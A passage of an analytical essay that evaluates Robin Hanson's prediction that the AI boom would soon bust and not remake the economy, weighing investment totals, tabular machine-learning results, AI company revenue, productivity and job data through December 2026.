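In the 2022 interview Hanson also named evidence that would count against him, including asset prices. If investors expected AI to remake the economy, they would bid up computers and the companies likely to own the new software. Even a 5 percent chance that Google would be the pivotal company within 20 years could move its share price substantially. Docker objected that Google was already very valuable and that machine-learning researchers were highly paid. Hanson replied that the dot-com boom had raised technology shares relative to other sectors more than anything in the previous ten years, and that AI did not seem to be the main reason for the value of Google or Apple.

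He also pointed to his job data, which had shown no revolution up to 2019. But he said the most direct sign was whether customers were paying for the latest systems, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that such products would bring in less than $1 billion. He recalled the term as ten years, but Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* gives the deadline as the start of 2025. Hanson said in the interview that forecasters on the site put his odds of winning at about 50–50. He argued that if people were unsure whether a technology would earn even a billion dollars, they could not be talking about a revolution in the world economy.

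By early 2025 the forecasters gave him a 0.1 percent chance of winning. *When will OpenAI’s revenue run rate exceed $10B?*, a prediction-market question, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on reports that the company's revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August 2023 and $2 billion a year in February 2024. At the February rate, OpenAI would have earned about $1.7 billion in the last ten months of 2024, passing the bet's $1 billion threshold without any further growth. Paoli (2025), in *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’ of the $10 billion*, reported that its revenue had reached $10 billion a year by June 2025. A billion dollars is tiny in the world economy, as Hanson had said, so his losing the bet does not show that a revolution had begun. But he had chosen paying customers as the most direct sign to watch, and they appeared within about a year.

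Hanson's timetable barely moved. In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he still thought human-level AI could take a century, and he still measured progress by how much human work machines had taken over. Shapira judged it by how many kinds of task AI could do and how well. He thought a car that could drive itself safely around San Francisco was important even before it displaced many drivers.

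The history of computer chess gave Hanson a reason to distrust that measure. In the 1960s, he told AI Impacts, people thought that a machine able to play chess could do anything, but most people kept their jobs after IBM's computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chess came up again in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, another podcast, as an example of a benchmark that predicts little about AI's performance in the economy. But job losses, his own measure, may appear long after the ability that causes them.

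The outline of the *Cognitive Revolution* interview also mentions human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, which sounds sooner than his earlier estimates. But it comes right after a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, so the figure was probably the time he thought remained before the pause, not a new forecast. In May 2025 he added a note to his post on the job study, saying that five more years of data changed little. Nothing in the note suggests that he had changed his mind.

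## How the prediction has fared up to December 2026

Hanson made four claims in 2016, and any one could be wrong even if the others were right. He thought that the AI boom would soon bust, that deep learning was worth using mainly on rare, very large problems, that the signs of an economic revolution were missing, and that the technology would not remake the world economy in two decades. The period covered by the last claim does not end until 2036.

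### Investment since 2016

Hanson gave no threshold for a bust. A 50 percent fall in annual investment from its previous peak seems reasonable, because investment would not fall that far in an ordinary bad year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly totals for investment in AI companies worldwide, counting takeovers, private investment, minority stakes and public offerings.

| Year | Investment ($ billion) | Change from earlier peak |
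|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33.8 | new peak |
| 2017 | 53.7 | new peak |
| 2018 | 79.6 | new peak |
| 2019 | 103.3 | new peak |
| 2020 | 221.9 | new peak |
| 2021 | 360.7 | new peak |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −44% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | −30% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | new peak |

Investment grew more than tenfold in the five years after Hanson's post and then fell by 44 percent in two years. That narrowly misses the 50 percent threshold for a bust, though it would meet a 40 percent threshold. Even so, it does not look like the bust Hanson predicted, because investment in 2023 was still about six times its 2016 level. Our World in Data also warns that interest rates and investor sentiment can move these figures for reasons unrelated to AI, and central banks were raising rates sharply in 2022 and 2023. Private investment in AI companies fell by only 28 percent, while the other deals, mostly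 takeovers, fell by 55 percent.

The dip lends some support to Hanson's remark in November 2022 that the boom was past its peak. Annual investment had peaked in 2021, kept falling for a year after ChatGPT came out, and did not pass the 2021 figure until 2025.

These figures leave out what companies spend on their own data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, or 2½ percent of GDP. That is already a larger share of GDP than the telecom buildout of the late 1990s reached. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection of $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032.

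### The fall in AI shares

On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, ending about 12 percent below its October record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall to the US midterm elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centres. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) also cited worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose to a record.

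The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, then fell more than 4 percent on 25 November, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). On 4 December the chip maker Nvidia was down more than 7 percent during trading, and EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* attributed the fall to doubts about whether AI sales could pay for the infrastructure.

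Share prices have fallen sharply so far, but a bust in Hanson's sense would also need a large and lasting fall in investment. Lower share prices could lead to lower investment, because companies that borrow to build data centres need willing lenders. Analysts at the bank UBS, quoted by Reuters, thought pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity the US was expected to add in 2028.

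Even if investment collapses in 2027, that will not show that Hanson was right to say "soon". Most investment booms end eventually, so a forecast that one will end needs a date to be worth much. Suppose a boom has a 10 percent chance of ending in any given year (an invented figure). The chance that it ends within ten years is then

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent,

and someone with no special insight who predicts a bust will probably see one within a decade. The boom has also grown so much that halving the 2025 figure would leave $291 billion, more than eight times the investment of 2016. And the companies that suffered most would probably be those that had bet on large language models, which Hanson's post did not discuss.

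### Deep learning on small problems

Hanson expected a bust because he thought deep learning needed too much data and too many specialists for most firms' problems. Much of the data he had in mind comes in tables, with a row for each customer, sale or loan. He was right about such data for roughly eight years.

In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues acknowledged that an older method, gradient-boosted decision trees, had dominated tabular data for 20 years. This method builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Neural networks struggled partly because tables differ so much. A column might hold prices in one table and blood pressures in another, so what a network learned from the first was of little use on the second.

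Their own model, TabPFN, is a neural network that learns a general method for completing tables. Hollmann and colleagues generated about 100 million artificial datasets from random cause-and-effect relationships, hid some of the values, and trained the network to fill them in. It can then predict the missing values in a new table without further training. On classification problems with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. On OpenML, a popular site for comparing such methods, 76 percent of the datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows.

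Later comparisons nearly reverse Hanson's claim. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets and found that models like TabPFN did well with up to 100,000 rows. Tuned conventional methods beat them on larger tables, and on data where the model must predict for a group it has never seen, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that its newest version ranked first overall on the same benchmark. Tuned combinations of conventional neural networks still did best on large, grouped and time-ordered data.

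The advantage extends to at least one ordinary business problem, credit risk. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat the best boosted-tree method on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers would default, and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender would lose. But *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found no such advantage in medicine, so a firm cannot assume that switching will help. The organisational obstacles Hanson listed, such as departments that will not share their data, also remain.

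Large language models are stronger evidence against his claim, because people use them for small jobs that no firm would have set up as a prediction project, such as drafting a letter or fixing a few lines of code. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 percent of people and 37 percent of workers in the US used generative AI by August 2025. Studies that Stanford HAI collected found productivity gains of 14 to 15 percent in customer support and 26 percent in software development.

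Estimates of how many firms use AI vary enormously:

- Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, reported about 18 percent of US firms at the end of 2025, from Census Bureau data.
- American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives 69 percent, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.
- Stanford HAI gives 88 percent of organisations, from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

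Much of the gap probably comes from firm size, since large firms are more likely to use AI and most firms are small. A firm also counts as a user even if it uses AI very little. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most US firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

Hanson may still have been right that a small part of the use accounts for most of the value. Stanford HAI describes a study that asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average among users was $125, but the median was $11.40. With 115 million users, the total comes to about $172 billion a year. The half who gave the lower answers can account for at most $8 billion of that, or less than 5 percent. But the people who valued the tools most tended to use them most often, which suggests that the value comes from many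 small tasks rather than the few enormous ones Hanson expected.

### Revenue and share prices

AI shares have risen greatly in value, which is the sign Hanson later added to his post. Furman calculated that seven companies accounted for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Among private companies, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and its rival Anthropic at $183 billion that September. In 2022 Hanson remarked that AI was not the main reason for technology companies' high value, which would be hard to say now.

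Revenue has grown very fast from almost nothing. Early in 2026 OpenAI was taking in $25 billion a year and Anthropic $19 billion, according to Stanford HAI, and three smaller developers added less than $1 billion between them. Hanson's test was whether the industry's revenue was a substantial fraction of world income. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the share was

$45 billion ÷ $120 trillion ≈ 0.04 percent.

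These five companies are only part of the industry, but ten times their revenue would still be less than half a percent of world output. If "substantial" means 5 percent of world output, the industry would need revenue of $6 trillion a year, about 130 times what these companies earned.

This test shares the weakness noted in Hanson's argument, that sellers keep only part of the value they create. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators have historically captured about 3 percent of the total gains from major technologies. The $172 billion value that Americans place on generative AI is several times what these developers earn worldwide. But it is only about half a percent of US GDP, which is still too small to be a revolution.

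The present share is also a poor predictor of the share in 2036. OpenAI's revenue grew about 25-fold in the two and a half years after August 2023. If the five companies' combined revenue kept growing at that rate, it would reach $6 trillion in about four years. Growth that fast almost never lasts, but revenue would still reach $6 trillion by 2036 at a much slower rate.

### Output and jobs so far

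The buildout has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, according to Furman, who used the Federal Reserve's main economic model. Spending on data centres was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of that went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The stock-market boom also made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Together, the buildout and the stock-market boom raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

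Furman also used the model to estimate that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That is well short of a recession, so a bust in investment could happen without much change in the wider economy, though Furman stressed that this was just one model.

These estimates count spending on AI but leave out any gain from using it at work, which is what would remake the economy. Furman thought the signs of such a gain were "debatable and not large". In July he had told Feng Difan that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ["Has AI really raised productivity?"], 2026). He expected annual growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some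 people in Silicon Valley hoped for. Over ten years, the extra point would make output per hour about 10 percent higher than otherwise, which would be consistent with Hanson's claim. Growth of 10 percent a year would multiply output per hour by 2.6 over the same period, which would contradict his claim.

The labour market shows little sign of a revolution. If the US had been losing jobs steadily since 2016, at the pace implied by the 47 percent forecast that Hanson attacked, nearly a quarter of the original jobs would be gone. Yet Furman described an economy that the Federal Reserve considered at full employment. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that productivity trends had stayed fairly steady in both the industries most exposed to AI and those least exposed.

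Young workers in exposed jobs may be an exception. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent from its 2024 level, according to Stanford HAI. Soto and colleagues cite evidence that firms are hiring fewer young people rather than laying more off, so the effect would not appear in layoff figures. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), also says AI may be partly responsible for new graduates' difficulties. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls such claims premature.

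Companies' explanations for layoffs don't help much in measuring AI's effect on jobs. The economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that technology companies were using AI as an excuse to cut the excess staff they had hired during and after the pandemic. Companies have a reason to cite efficiency rather than admit a hiring mistake, so counts of layoffs blamed on AI may be too high, though they also leave out jobs that companies never fill because of AI.

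Driverless taxis, the one exception Hanson named, now carry paying passengers in several US cities. Alphabet's Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. Even four times as many rides would replace only about 10,000 drivers, if a human driver gives 100 rides a week. Hanson's measure was the automation of driving and another ten jobs as big. Driving employs perhaps 4 million people, and its automation has barely begun.

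### The ten years that remain

Economists who expect slow change often point to bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve may limit growth, however good machines become at the rest. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill a third of everyone's working time, and production needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Workers could then spend all their time on the remaining tasks, and output would rise by at most 50 percent. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 4 percent a year, which would be unusually fast for a rich country but would not amount to a new kind of economy.

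Others doubt the technology's value more broadly. The economist Paul Krugman is a prominent critic of the boom. Smith (2026) accused him of a blind spot about new technology in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*. In 1998 Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Internet shares crashed in 2000, but his forecast about the economy was wrong. A crash in AI shares would likewise not show what effect AI will have had by 2036.

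The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects far faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

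That estimate is rough and concerns a single company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November at less than 4 percent. Either progress has accelerated a great deal or the measurement is inaccurate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but several of their simpler methods, which extend recent trends in different ways, also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

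If they are right, the bottleneck argument becomes much weaker for office work, because few tasks there would still need a person. Physical work, construction, energy supply and regulation could still hold the economy back. Firms would have about eight years to deal with those before Hanson's two decades end. We cannot judge from the past ten years of data whether that is long enough, because firms have never had such a system.
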